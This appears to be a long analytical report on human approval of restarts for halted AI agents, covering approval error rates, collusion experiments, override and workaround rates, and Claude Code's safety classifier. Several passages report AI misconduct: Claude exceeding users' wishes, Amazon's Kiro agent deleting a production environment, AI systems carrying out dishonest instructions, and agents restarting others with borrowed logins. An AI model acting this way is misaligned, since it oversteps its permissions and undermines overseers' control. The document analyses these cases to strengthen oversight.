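Citibank had three people check a payment in August 2020, and all three made the same mistake. The bank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent almost $900 million. As Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains, the payment was part of a restructuring of $1.8 billion in loans, most of which weren't due for another three years. To process it in the bank's software, Flexcube, staff had to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan,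 then divert the principal (the sum originally borrowed) to an internal account so that only the interest left the bank.

To divert the principal, the contractor who entered the payment had to set three fields on the screen, but set only one. A second contractor checked the entry, and a senior manager at Citibank approved it. All three believed that one field was enough. The software, Flexcube, warned them that money would leave the bank, but they expected the interest to leave, and the warning didn't give an amount. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. A court let them keep it, but an appeals court overturned that decision in 2022.

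A fourth reviewer with the same belief about the three fields would also have approved the payment. But anyone who checked how much money was about to leave the bank would have found a figure more than a hundred times too large. Similarly, the second approver of a restart could list every payment the agent would make in its first hour and compare the total with the invoices, instead of rereading the agent's settings.

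### How people approve an agent's requests

Claude Code traditionally asked its user for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks. Plans come up less often than permission requests and are more interesting to read. Users may also reject a safe plan because they want something different.

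A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are checking badly. If 97% of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. In the restart example, 69% of halted agents are safe, so a perfect approver would approve 69% of restarts. The approver who passes 20% of unsafe agents and refuses 10% of safe ones would approve 68%, and a third person could approve 69% at random without reading anything.

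To tell these people apart, a company has to know the right answer in at least some cases. It could plant faults and count how many the approvers catch, or have an expert recheck a sample of past approvals. Other signs are weaker but easier to collect. If people approve a ten-page report within seconds, or reject dangerous requests no more often than harmless ones, they probably aren't reading what they're given.

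In a test Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers, each tester saw one permission request partway through a coding session that the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

If each tester catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, two testers working independently would catch 25%. Anthropic's automated classifier, a separate AI system that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. Matching it would take about fifteen independent testers.

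The results also show that a person might add little to the classifier. It missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those, or 5%, so a human check after the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers and the classifier had erred independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too.

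This was a company's study of its own product. The testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own code and may have guessed that nothing dangerous would happen. But data from actual use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users mostly chose which mode to work in, so differences in their tasks may explain part of the gap.

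The classifier also makes mistakes, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who tells Claude to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Human approvers can make a similar mistake by assuming that a colleague's signature covers more than the colleague checked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

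The classifier is an independent check because it sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations. The agent therefore can't talk it into approving something. Anthropic also tried a version that saw those explanations and the results of earlier actions, and it did worse on the test of overreaching actions. Restart approvers could likewise review what the agent did before reading the engineer's account of why it is now safe.

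A company whose agent halts seven times a year will never learn much about its approvers from real restarts, but it can learn more from drills. In ten practice cases, each with a planted fault, an approver who catches 80% of faults will find eight on average, while one who catches only half has about a 5% chance of finding eight or more. The company should also include some cases without faults, or approvers could pass by refusing everything. The same method works for people who review an AI agent's code, using planted bugs.

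### The EU's two-person rule for identifying people

Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system unless the match has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. These systems include software that compares faces on a camera feed with a list of wanted people. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

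EU or national lawmakers can lift the requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. A wrong match can do the most harm in these fields, since it may lead to an arrest or a deportation. The Act's preamble says that one of the two people may be the system's operator and that an automatic log of their separate checks could be sufficient. Such a log would show that two people had confirmed a match, but not how carefully they had looked. The nurses in Sydney also signed for thousands of double checks that were not independent.

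No one seems to have published a measurement of how many false matches this rule prevents, so it has to be judged on related evidence. Both verifiers start from a match that the software proposed, so the software has primed them both even if they never speak to each other. Accepting a false match is a commission error, and in Skitka's experiment adding a second person didn't reduce commission errors. Explaining automation bias did reduce them. This gives some support to another part of Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system.

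An agency could make the two checks more useful by occasionally giving verifiers two photographs it knows are of different people. It would then learn how often each verifier accepts a false match, and how often both accept the same one. It should also show each verifier the photographs without the software's confidence score or the other verifier's answer. A reader might take "separately" in the Act to require hiding the other answer, but the Act doesn't say so.

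### When a second approver is worth having

A second approver's value depends on what share of the first one's mistakes they catch, which may be far lower than the share of unsafe restarts they would catch working alone. With the figures from the restart example, the first approver's wrongful approvals cost an average of £1,127 per halt. A second approver who catches 80% of them saves £902 but also refuses some safe restarts that the first one had approved, at a cost of £124, so the net saving is £778. If they catch only 5%, as the testers did with the classifier's mistakes, they save £56, which is less than the £124 cost of refusing safe restarts. Below about 11%, a second approver costs more than they save, even if their time is free.

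A second approver will catch more mistakes if they have information that the first lacks. In the forged email case, one approver could study the agent's logs while the other phones suppliers to confirm their bank details. But then only one person examines each source. Suppose an approver finds 80% of the faults in a source when checking it alone, but only 60% in each when checking both in the same time. If two approvers both check both sources and judge independently, they will together find 84%, slightly more than if they had divided the work. If they judge independently only half the time, and otherwise catch or miss the same faults, they will find 72%, so dividing the work is better.

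Sending every case to both approvers at the same time keeps the second from knowing that the first said yes. It adds only about 0.3 reviews per halt, because the first approver refuses about a third of restarts. The approval software can hide each answer until both have submitted theirs. If they disagree, they can compare reasons, and the one with doubts will already have put them in writing.

Approvers also need enough time and few enough requests to pay attention. A company that asks the same two people to approve dozens of small actions every day shouldn't expect them to review a restart carefully. It would do better to let software handle routine requests and keep the second person for decisions where a mistake could cost thousands of pounds. Anyone who is unsure should also be free to ask for a second check when the rules don't require one.

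A second check seems to work best on questions with a definite answer. When the Sydney nurses chose to double-check, most of the improvement came from fewer wrong doses (17 per 100, compared with 29 when one nurse checked alone). Whether an agent is safe to restart is a much vaguer question than whether a dose is right. Approvers are more likely to catch a mistake if they have to find out whether the forged account number still appears anywhere in the agent's memory, and whether the unrepaired version failed the test that the new one passed.

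## How often approvers collude

Two careful approvers give no protection if both want the wrong result. A company that divides a task between a clerk and a checker assumes that they won't collude. If one employee in ten would take a bribe, and the company pairs employees at random, both members would take one in only one pair in a hundred. But collusion can be more common than that, because colleagues can find out whether the other is willing, and one can persuade the other.

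### When collusion pays

Suppose the invoice agent has a fault that makes it overpay one builder, and the builder offers the restart approvers £10,000 to restart it unrepaired. An approver who cares only about money will join in if their share of the bribe is larger than the expected penalty, including the extra risk of trusting a partner. Say the company's own checks have a 10% chance of uncovering the deal, each partner has a 5% chance of reporting it, and anyone the company catches loses £30,000 in pay and fines. If n approvers have to collude, each expects to lose:

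£30,000 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95^(n − 1))

With two approvers, each receives £5,000 and expects to lose £4,350, so the deal just pays. Adding a third cuts each share to £3,333 and raises each approver's expected loss to £5,633, because one more person might talk, so the deal no longer pays.

The table gives the smallest bribe that would pay under several rules. The last column assumes that each approver has a 10% chance of being willing to take such a bribe, independently of the others.

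| Approvals needed | Smallest bribe that pays | Chance that enough approvers are willing |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | £3,000 | 10% |
| Two of two | £8,700 | 1% |
| Three of three | £16,900 | 0.1% |
| Any two of five | £8,700 | 8.1% |
| Two drawn by lot from five | £8,700 | 1% |

Letting any two of five people approve a restart is convenient when some are on holiday, but it protects against bribery only slightly better than a single approver. The builder can look for the two most willing people, although each approach to an honest one risks exposure. The person who wants the restart shouldn't choose the approvers, and drawing two names by lot after each halt prevents this.

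In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole modelled collusion in a firm where the owner relies on a supervisor to report on a worker. The worker can pay the supervisor to keep quiet, so the owner has to make reporting worth at least as much as silence. In the example, each of two approvers gains £650 on average from colluding (£5,000 less £4,350), so a £1,000 reward for reporting the builder's offer would make reporting the better choice. A reward could also tempt someone to invent an offer, so the company would have to investigate before paying.

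Two approvers who have colluded once will do it again for less money, because each has seen the other keep quiet and reporting would end the payments. If this cuts the risk of a report from 5% to 1%, they will accept £6,540, a quarter less than before. A fixed pair of approvers would handle all seven of the company's halts each year together. If the company instead draws two approvers from five for each halt, any given pair will work together about once every 17 months. But with rotation, each approver sees fewer restarts and knows the agent less well.

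Rotating approvers may achieve little if they all belong to the same close team. Schikora (2010), in *Four Essays on Corruption and Cooperation*, models how repeated dealings sustain bribery when nobody can enforce the bargain in court. If clients share information, they can all refuse to deal with an official who takes a bribe and does nothing in return, so the official has more reason to deliver. A larger group makes this threat stronger, but its members also bear more of the harm from corruption, so the model predicts that corruption is most stable in groups of intermediate size. The theory is about whole societies, but it gives a company another reason to take at least one approver from outside the team that runs the agent.

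### Experiments with a second official

All of this assumes that each approver decides separately. In economics experiments where two people could communicate by chat, adding a second official has sometimes made bribery more common.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, ran a bribery game with 192 participants in Munich, who earned about €14 on average. One player could send an official up to 12 units, worth five cents each, and the experimenter tripled the amount. An official who accepted could do the sender a favour that gave the sender 16 units, cost the official 4 and took 24 from outsiders. The outsiders were other participants or, in some sessions, the charity Doctors Without Borders. Partners stayed together for ten rounds, and the instructions never mentioned bribery.

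With one official, 25% of possible deals succeeded. With two officials who each received the full amount, 47% did. When the two had to split both the bribe and the cost of the favour, 42% did, so splitting the money reduced corruption, but by much less than deciding together increased it. Deals succeeded more often with two officials even though the rules favoured honesty. The two first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute. After that, a single refusal blocked the deal.

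Most of the extra corruption came from officials changing their minds. When both officials in a pair received the full amount, both wanted to grant the favour from the start in 24% of cases, about the same as the success rate with one official. They disagreed at first in another 32%, and nearly three quarters of those disagreements ended in a corrupt deal. In the chats, 56% of statements were about how to make more money in later rounds, and only 12% mentioned the harm to others.

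Fewer than thirty pairs took part, and the game rewarded patience as well as dishonesty. A purely selfish official would have kept the money and done nothing in return, so pairs may have been more corrupt partly because they planned ahead better. An approver who took a bribe might face a similar choice, since a builder who gets no restart won't pay again.

*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found that teams of three were more corrupt than individuals, both as bribers and as officials, in China and in Germany. The exception was German women, who were less corrupt in groups than alone. The study's published dataset, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), covers 504 students from the universities of Kassel and Nankai. All-male groups were the most corrupt in Germany and mixed groups were the most corrupt in China, so there is no general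 lesson about whom to put on a panel.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, got a different result when they put the second person on the briber's side, so that two people had to agree before offering a bribe. Adding the second person made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

The difference between the studies that may matter most for restarts is whether participants could talk to each other. Schikora's officials and the teams in China and Germany could, whereas Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's bribers couldn't. Horten tested the effect of communication directly in a student seminar paper at the University of Passau, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (2018). A firm could offer two officials a bribe, which succeeded only if both accepted, and some pairs could chat for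 30 seconds beforehand. Pairs accepted 25% of the bribes they were offered when they couldn't chat and 41% when they could.

Individually, officials accepted 50% of bribes without the chat and 52% with it, so talking hardly changed how willing each was to accept. Two people who each accept half the time, independently, will both accept a quarter of the time, which is exactly what happened without the chat. With it, pairs more often made the same choice, whether honest or corrupt, and both officials accepted 41% of the time. That is still below 50%, so the second official may have blocked some bribes even when the two could talk. Horten had no group with a single official to confirm this. The 177 participants received snacks instead of cash, and the harm to society was the experimenter tearing up a sheet of paper.

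The effect of discussion is another reason for approvers to vote before they talk to each other. An approver who later changes a refusal to an approval should have to write down what new fact persuaded them, even if it is "We'll miss the launch", and someone outside the panel should read the explanation.

### Why a partner makes dishonesty easier

People sometimes cheat more with a partner, even without discussing it. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, paired German participants for a dice game. The first player rolled a die in private and typed in the result. The second player saw that number, then rolled in private and typed in a result too. If the two numbers matched, each player earned that many euros. Otherwise, neither earned anything. Each pair played twenty rounds.

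Honest players would match in 16.7% of rounds, but the twenty pairs reported matches in 81.5%. When 36 other people each played both parts, they reported matches in 55%, so people cheated a great deal alone and more in pairs. Half of the second players reported a match in every round. Doubling the payments in a British follow-up made no difference.

The pairs seem to have communicated through the numbers they typed. In five pairs, the first player reported a six every time, and all five partners reported a match every time. Only five of the other fifteen second players always reported a match. An approver who signs every restart within a minute may send a colleague a similar signal. Hiding each approver's answer until both have voted would conceal that signal for one restart, but colleagues soon learn each other's habits.

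Cheating was unusually easy in this setting, because nobody could check a private roll and only the experimenter lost money. *Collaborative dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the wider research on people who lie together. As Leib later explained in *Scientific American*, dishonesty spreads between partners, but groups are more honest when they believe that their lies hurt other people. A restart form could therefore name the suppliers who would lose money if the agent failed again. This might not be enough, since Schikora's officials made deals even though they knew that other people or a charity would pay for them.

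People may collude partly because it lets them share the blame. In *Easier Together*, Verbel (2024) had 174 students at the University of Nottingham decide whether to act corruptly as a public official. In one game, a citizen offered a bribe, and accepting it gave the official and the citizen £2 each while a third person lost £4. In another game, the official could bring about the same result alone by embezzling. The students accepted the bribe 59% of the time and embezzled 50% of the time.

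Verbel attributes the gap to shared responsibility, but the students may also have wanted to do a favour for someone who had made them an offer. In a third game, the official again acted alone but would take only £1 from each of two people, and 60% did so. So the amount and spread of the harm mattered about as much as having a partner. In a separate survey, 76% of students rated accepting the bribe as very socially inappropriate, the harshest of the four ratings. Telling approvers that collusion is wrong probably won't add much to what they already believe.

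### What detected frauds can establish

Laboratory games involve strangers and small sums. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, collects cases from workplaces, where people know each other and can lose their jobs. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which employees, managers or owners defrauded their own organisations. More than one person took part in 49% of the cases.

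| People who took part | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Three people who split $324,000 equally would get $108,000 each, about twice what the typical lone fraudster took. So sharing the money doesn't necessarily mean each person gets less, unlike in the example with the fixed bribe. Groups may take more because they can defeat more controls, as ACFE suggests, but a large fraud may also need more people. Accomplices often come from outside the organisation. Vendors made up 29% of them and customers 11%, while other employees made up 48%. Changing the second approver doesn't stop the first from colluding with a builder.

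None of this shows how often approvers collude. To calculate that, ACFE would also need to know how many approvers had the chance to collude and didn't. Ten corrupt pairs would be a rate of 1% among 1,000 pairs of approvers and 0.01% among 100,000, but a survey of frauds would look the same in both cases.

The 49% figure covers only detected frauds, so the share of all frauds that involve collusion may be different. If companies catch lone fraudsters twice as often as groups, the true share is about 66%. If they catch groups twice as often, because any member may talk, it is about 32%. ACFE's method probably also raises the figure, because it asks each examiner to describe the single largest fraud they investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and frauds by groups tend to be larger.

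The examiners also named the main weakness that allowed each fraud. In 33% of cases the organisation lacked internal controls, in 19% someone overrode the controls it had, and in 18% managers failed to review the work. Collusion wasn't on the published list of weaknesses, so it can't be ranked against them. But a company worried about two approvers colluding should first make sure that a second approver is required and that a manager can't bypass the rule.

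Organisations that rotated jobs or made staff take holidays had a median loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 for the others, and they uncovered frauds after eight months rather than twelve. Someone who takes over a colleague's work may well notice a false invoice. However, rotation may explain only part of these differences. Only 8% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had this control, compared with 32% of larger ones, and organisations that rotate staff probably have other good controls too.

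The chance that somebody talks seems to matter more than the example assumed. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as any other method, and over half of the tips came from employees. Organisations that offered rewards to whistleblowers had median losses 7% lower than those that didn't, which is weak support for Tirole's remedy. Organisations with a hotline had losses 33% lower. Giving people a safe way to report a colleague may therefore help more than paying them to do it, though these comparisons have the same weakness as the one for rotation. Leib also suggests forgiving people who come forward about their own part in a fraud, which would make every partner a greater risk to the others.

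Screening approvers for past crimes would achieve little. In 88% of the cases, nobody had ever charged the main perpetrator with fraud.

### When the motive is a deadline

An approver is more likely to want a restart because of a deadline or lost revenue than because of a bribe. Approvers have to divide a bribe, but each can receive the full reward for meeting a deadline. Suppose each approver gets a £5,000 bonus if the agent is running at the end of the quarter, and they agree to ignore a failed test. If the company finds out, it will probably treat this as poor judgement, so assume discovery costs each of them £5,000 instead of £30,000. With the same chances of discovery as before, three approvers would each expect to lose £939, and ten would each expect to lose £2,164. Even with ten approvers, each one's bonus would exceed the expected loss, so adding signatures is a poor defence when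 all the approvers want the same thing.

Pressure of this kind appears in the fraud cases. ACFE lists excessive pressure from within the organisation as the warning sign with the highest median loss, $532,000. Examiners reported it in only 5% of all cases, but in 16% of those involving false financial statements, where the aim is often to make results look better. Restarting an unsafe agent to meet a target is more like falsifying financial statements than stealing cash.

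Approvers can also collude without anyone proposing it. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023) treat leaders' wilful ignorance of their subordinates' dishonesty as a main form of collaborative corruption. Their example is Volkswagen, where top managers deliberately ignored a fraudulent method of making cars' emissions look lower. A restart approver could do the same by never asking for the test results. This differs from an honest shared mistake because the approver is avoiding the results, whereas someone who had misread them would want to know. The log of the evidence each approver saw can help distinguish the two.

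Changing what approvers gain from a restart is likely to do more than adding approvers. In another version of Weisel and Shalvi's dice game, the second player got a fixed €1 per round whatever the two reported. Matches fell from 81.5% to 41.5%, below the rate for people playing alone but still more than twice the honest rate. Fixing the first player's pay instead had nearly the same effect. A company should therefore choose approvers whose bonuses and targets don't depend on the agent. If possible, it should do the same for the engineer who prepares the evidence. Some approvers will still help a colleague under pressure, as many second players helped the first when they had nothing to gain.

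That engineer may also have an AI system do the dishonest part. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, people could delegate a task that paid more for cheating to an AI system. They asked for more cheating when they could give the system a general goal than when they had to spell out what it should do. AI systems were also much more likely than human assistants to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it.

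An engineer who would never falsify a test result might tell an AI system to "make the strongest case for restarting by Friday" and not look closely at what it left out. A human assistant given that instruction might object or tell someone. If a company lets an AI system draft the restart report, approvers should see both the engineer's instructions to it and the original test results.

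## Overrides, workarounds and the cost of a slow restart

One person in a hurry can defeat a restart rule that requires two approvers, without colluding with anyone. Suppose an operator halts the invoice agent on a Friday afternoon. One of the two approvers is on a plane, and a supplier threatens to stop deliveries unless the company pays by six. A manager might override the rule and restart the agent alone with an emergency permission, or the approver still in the office might work around it by using the absent colleague's password to give the second approval.

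The company should count overrides and workarounds separately, because its software records overrides but may not detect workarounds. If the company removes the emergency permission, recorded overrides will fall to zero, but that is no improvement if staff start sharing passwords.

Adding approvers can make workarounds more common. In the earlier example, three independent approvers let through 0.8% of unsafe agents and two let through 4%. But if one person signs for all three when the others are hard to reach, 20% get through. If this happens in more than one restart in six, the three-person rule is less safe than a two-person rule that everyone follows.

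### Emergency access to medical records

Hospitals restrict which records each employee can open, but a doctor treating an unconscious patient can't wait for someone to grant access. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, argues that clinicians must be able to bypass the restrictions in unexpected situations. Many systems allow this if the clinician gives a reason, a practice known as "breaking the glass".

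Norwegian hospitals have had two routes for staff to override the access rules on patient records. One is for emergencies, and the other is for ordinary work that the rules don't cover, such as a call from a former patient. The master's thesis *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014) summarises a study of one month's use at eight hospitals. Staff used the route for ordinary work in 17% of all record look-ups, and used the emergency route only 67 times.

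The 17% figure depends heavily on what the researchers counted. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, which apparently draws on the same logs, reports that staff had authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and that about 45% of users had done this. A patient's record may be opened dozens of times, and it counts towards that half if even one look-up was self-authorised. Hystad gives the 67 emergency uses as 0.07% of look-ups, but that percentage fits the 100,000 patient records much better.

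By any of these counts, the ordinary override route was no longer an exception. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006) had already concluded from one hospital's logs that uses of the route were "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". At Oslo's Rikshospitalet, staff used it to open about 15% of the documents they accessed, and a third of its heaviest users didn't deliberately choose the reason they gave.

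Staff used the emergency route only about twice a day across eight hospitals, perhaps because they had another way to deal with everyday problems. That was few enough for somebody to look into each use, which Norway's guidance in *Fact sheet 14 Access control* requires hospitals to do. Letting a duty officer reverse simple mistakes could likewise keep a company's emergency restart for emergencies, but the company would have to monitor how often people went to the duty officer instead.

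### Barcodes, machine guards and locks

In hospitals with barcode systems, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the system raises an alert if something doesn't match. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examines how nurses got around these checks. Nurses in the five-hospital study overrode alerts for 4.2% of the patients they charted and 10.3% of the medications they gave, according to Today's Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors.

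Neither figure is the share of alerts that nurses dismissed, which depends on how often the system raised them. Nurses dismissed about 82% of the medication alerts if the system raised one for every eight medications, but about 21% if it raised one for every two. Some overrides were probably right, since a barcode can be unreadable when the medicine is correct.

The overrides also don't include workarounds, in which the nurse avoids the alert. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a nurse who couldn't scan a smudged label and copied the label from the hospital's ordering system instead. The system compared the order with itself, so it was bound to find a match. Koppel and colleagues identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause, including missing barcodes and the need to wake a patient to scan a wristband. These numbers count types, so they don't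 show how often nurses used workarounds.

German safety specialists have estimated how often factory staff bypass the guards and sensors that protect them from machines. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports 940 responses, mainly about metalworking companies. On average, the specialists estimated that staff had permanently bypassed 14% of protective devices and temporarily bypassed another 23%. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published by Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), reports a later survey of 839 people in many industries. They estimated that staff had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where the bypass was permanent.

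The drop from 37% to 27% may not be an improvement, because the first figure is a share of devices and the second a share of machines. If staff bypass one of a machine's three guards, only a third of its devices are bypassed, but the whole machine counts as bypassed. The industries differed too, and in wood and metal companies the later estimate was 39.6% of machines. Both surveys collected opinions instead of inspecting a random sample of machines.

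When the later survey asked which tasks most often led people to bypass guards, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting, since people often need to see a machine moving to find out what is wrong. Engineers repairing a halted agent likewise often need to see it running, so exempting test copies from the restart rule also removes a reason to get around it.

Just over half of DGUV's respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a bypassed safeguard. Where managers tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that safeguards were bypassed on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Tolerance may encourage bypassing, but managers may also tolerate it because their machines are hard to use with the safeguards in place.

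Lockout rules are closer to a restart rule, because they control who may switch a machine back on during repairs. *Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues, 2008) draws on summaries of 592 fatal American incidents between 1984 and 1997. In 348 of them (59%), nobody had tried to lock the machine off. In one case, a supervisor started a mixer from a remote control panel without knowing that a worker was inside cleaning it. Only seven incidents resulted from a mechanical failure after workers had used the proper procedures.

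This doesn't mean that workers skipped lockout in 59% of repairs. If they locked the machine in 90% of repairs, and doing so cut the risk of death by 95%, the unlocked 10% would still account for 69% of the deaths. To find out how often workers skip lockout, someone would also have to count the repairs in which nobody died.

The US lockout rule took effect in 1990. *Effects of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's control of hazardous energy* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues, 2007) found that the rate of machinery deaths in manufacturing then fell by 4.6% a year until 2001, after barely changing in the 1980s. But the rate also fell by 4.5% a year in construction, which the rule didn't cover. After adjusting for changes in the economy and the workforce, the researchers found no significant effect. The plausible range for the rule's effect was from about 20 fewer deaths a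 year to 35 more, whereas the regulator's forecast implied at least 64 fewer. The researchers put their chance of detecting a drop of the predicted size at only 50% to 80%, so they may have missed one.

The regulator's own review was more favourable, crediting the rule with cutting deaths from unexpected start-ups in car and steel making by 20% to 55%, according to EHS Today's *Groups*. However, Bulzacchelli and colleagues note that the car study covered only the years after the rule, and the steel study gave lockout deaths only as a share of all deaths. Neither study is a sound basis for crediting the rule with a fall in deaths.

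The share of fatal incidents in which nobody had tried to lock the machine off hardly changed, from 59.6% before the 1990 lockout rule to 57.2% after. Locking a machine off could still protect the people who do it, because some employers used lockout before 1990 and others may have ignored the rule afterwards. A company that announces a two-person restart rule for its AI agents could see just as little change in practice unless its software enforces the rule.

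### Ways around a restart rule

No published study seems to measure how often people share passwords in maker-checker systems. The fraud examiners found that someone overrode controls in 19% of cases, but that figure measures overrides rather than password sharing. A bank could make a rough estimate by calculating the share of payments needing two people for which both approvals came from the same computer within a minute. This would miss colleagues who share passwords but use separate computers, and would wrongly include honest colleagues who share a desk.

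The table lists likely ways around a restart rule for agents, with a rate that a company could measure for each.

| Route | Override or workaround | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A standing emergency approver restarts the agent alone | Override | Emergency restarts, as a share of all restarts |
| One person approves from two accounts | Workaround | Restarts with both approvals from one device, as a share of all two-person restarts |
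| Someone launches a fresh copy | Workaround | Halts during which a copy ran on real accounts, as a share of all halts |
| Someone records a restart as a configuration change | Workaround | Changes that set a halted agent running, as a share of all changes to halted agents |
| An agent restarts another with an engineer's login | Workaround, unless the company deliberately granted that power | Restarts that an agent ordered, as a share of all restarts |

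Relabelling a restart may be an honest mistake. An engineer who raises the invoice agent's spending limit from zero to £5,000 has changed one setting, and may not think of it as a restart. The software should therefore require the panel's approval for any change that would let a halted agent act on real accounts.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In December 2025, an AI agent with an engineer's permissions was involved in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The Financial Times report *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) cites four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers use to explore their costs. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

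Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval for the changes, though they normally would have.

Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions. It says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a person working by hand. The disruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and the company received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

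These accounts of the cause are largely compatible. With narrower permissions, Kiro couldn't have deleted the environment, but a person with the same permissions might not have deleted it. The accounts do conflict over whether there was a second outage. Employees described an earlier one involving another of the company's AI tools, but Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

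Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If one engineer's approval lets an agent work unsupervised all week, that engineer has reviewed the agent's access but none of its changes.

In March 2026, after a run of serious failures on Amazon's shopping website, a senior executive told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the internal documents and Amazon's reply. The company denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It said that only one incident had involved AI, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated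 internal wiki. The agent needed no permissions in that case because the engineer made the change.

An agent with the kind of access Kiro had in the December outage could restart a halted agent, and the log would show the name of the engineer whose login it used. Agents should therefore never use an engineer's login, and their own logins shouldn't include permission to restart agents or approve restarts. Kiro didn't evade a restart rule itself, because nobody had halted it before the outage.

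### Whether a slow restart discourages stopping

A restart rule can also do harm when everyone obeys it, by making operators reluctant to stop the agent. Some of that reluctance would be rational. Suppose each day without the invoice agent costs £1,000, so the £2,000 false stop in the earlier example lasted two days. If only one of the five operators is alarmed, the chance that the agent is unsafe is 17%, and a stop is worthwhile only if a false one would cost less than about £3,700. If the panel takes four days to restart a safe agent, a false stop would cost £4,000, so the lone operator should leave the agent running.

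Adding an approver can cost more than it saves if the longer wait makes operators slightly more reluctant to stop an agent. Going from two approvers to three saved £69 per halt, or about £9 a week. But if the wait lowers each operator's chance of stopping an unsafe agent from 30% to 28%, mistakes cost about £11 a week more, even if false alarms fall in proportion.

Nobody appears to have measured this effect directly. The evidence from other kinds of stop is consistent with it but has other explanations. Pilots may continue unstable approaches because going around takes extra time and fuel, or because most of these landings end safely. Claude Code's users interrupt it readily, but there is no comparison group of users who had to wait for a panel to restart it.

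Among DGUV's respondents, 45.4% thought that people frequently or permanently bypassed movable machine guards, many of which stop the machine when opened. For light barriers and similar devices, which DGUV says people generally find less of a hindrance, the figure was 14.9%. This suggests that people are more likely to disable a safeguard that interrupts their work. But movable guards may also be easier to bypass, and the percentages are shares of respondents, not of guards.

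A company could use drills to test the effect properly. It could tell a random half of its operators that a restart takes ten minutes and the other half that it takes two days, then plant the same fault for everyone and count how many in each group stop the agent. Reliably detecting a fall from 30% to 20% would take about 300 operators in each group, so several companies might have to run the test together. Detecting a fall from 30% to 28% would take about 8,000 in each group, so an effect large enough to cancel the benefit of a third approver could go unnoticed indefinitely.

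### Making the rule easier to follow

If the company keeps a way for two employees to make urgent payments by hand, it can pay the Friday supplier and leave the agent off. False stops also become less disruptive, so operators have less reason to hesitate before stopping the agent.

When only the agent can do the work, an emergency restart should be narrow and temporary. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes that emergency access to medical records open only the smallest set relevant to the emergency. Similarly, a manager could restart only the invoice agent to pay a list of overdue bills, and it would then halt automatically. Without the automatic halt, a restart meant for one evening could last for months.

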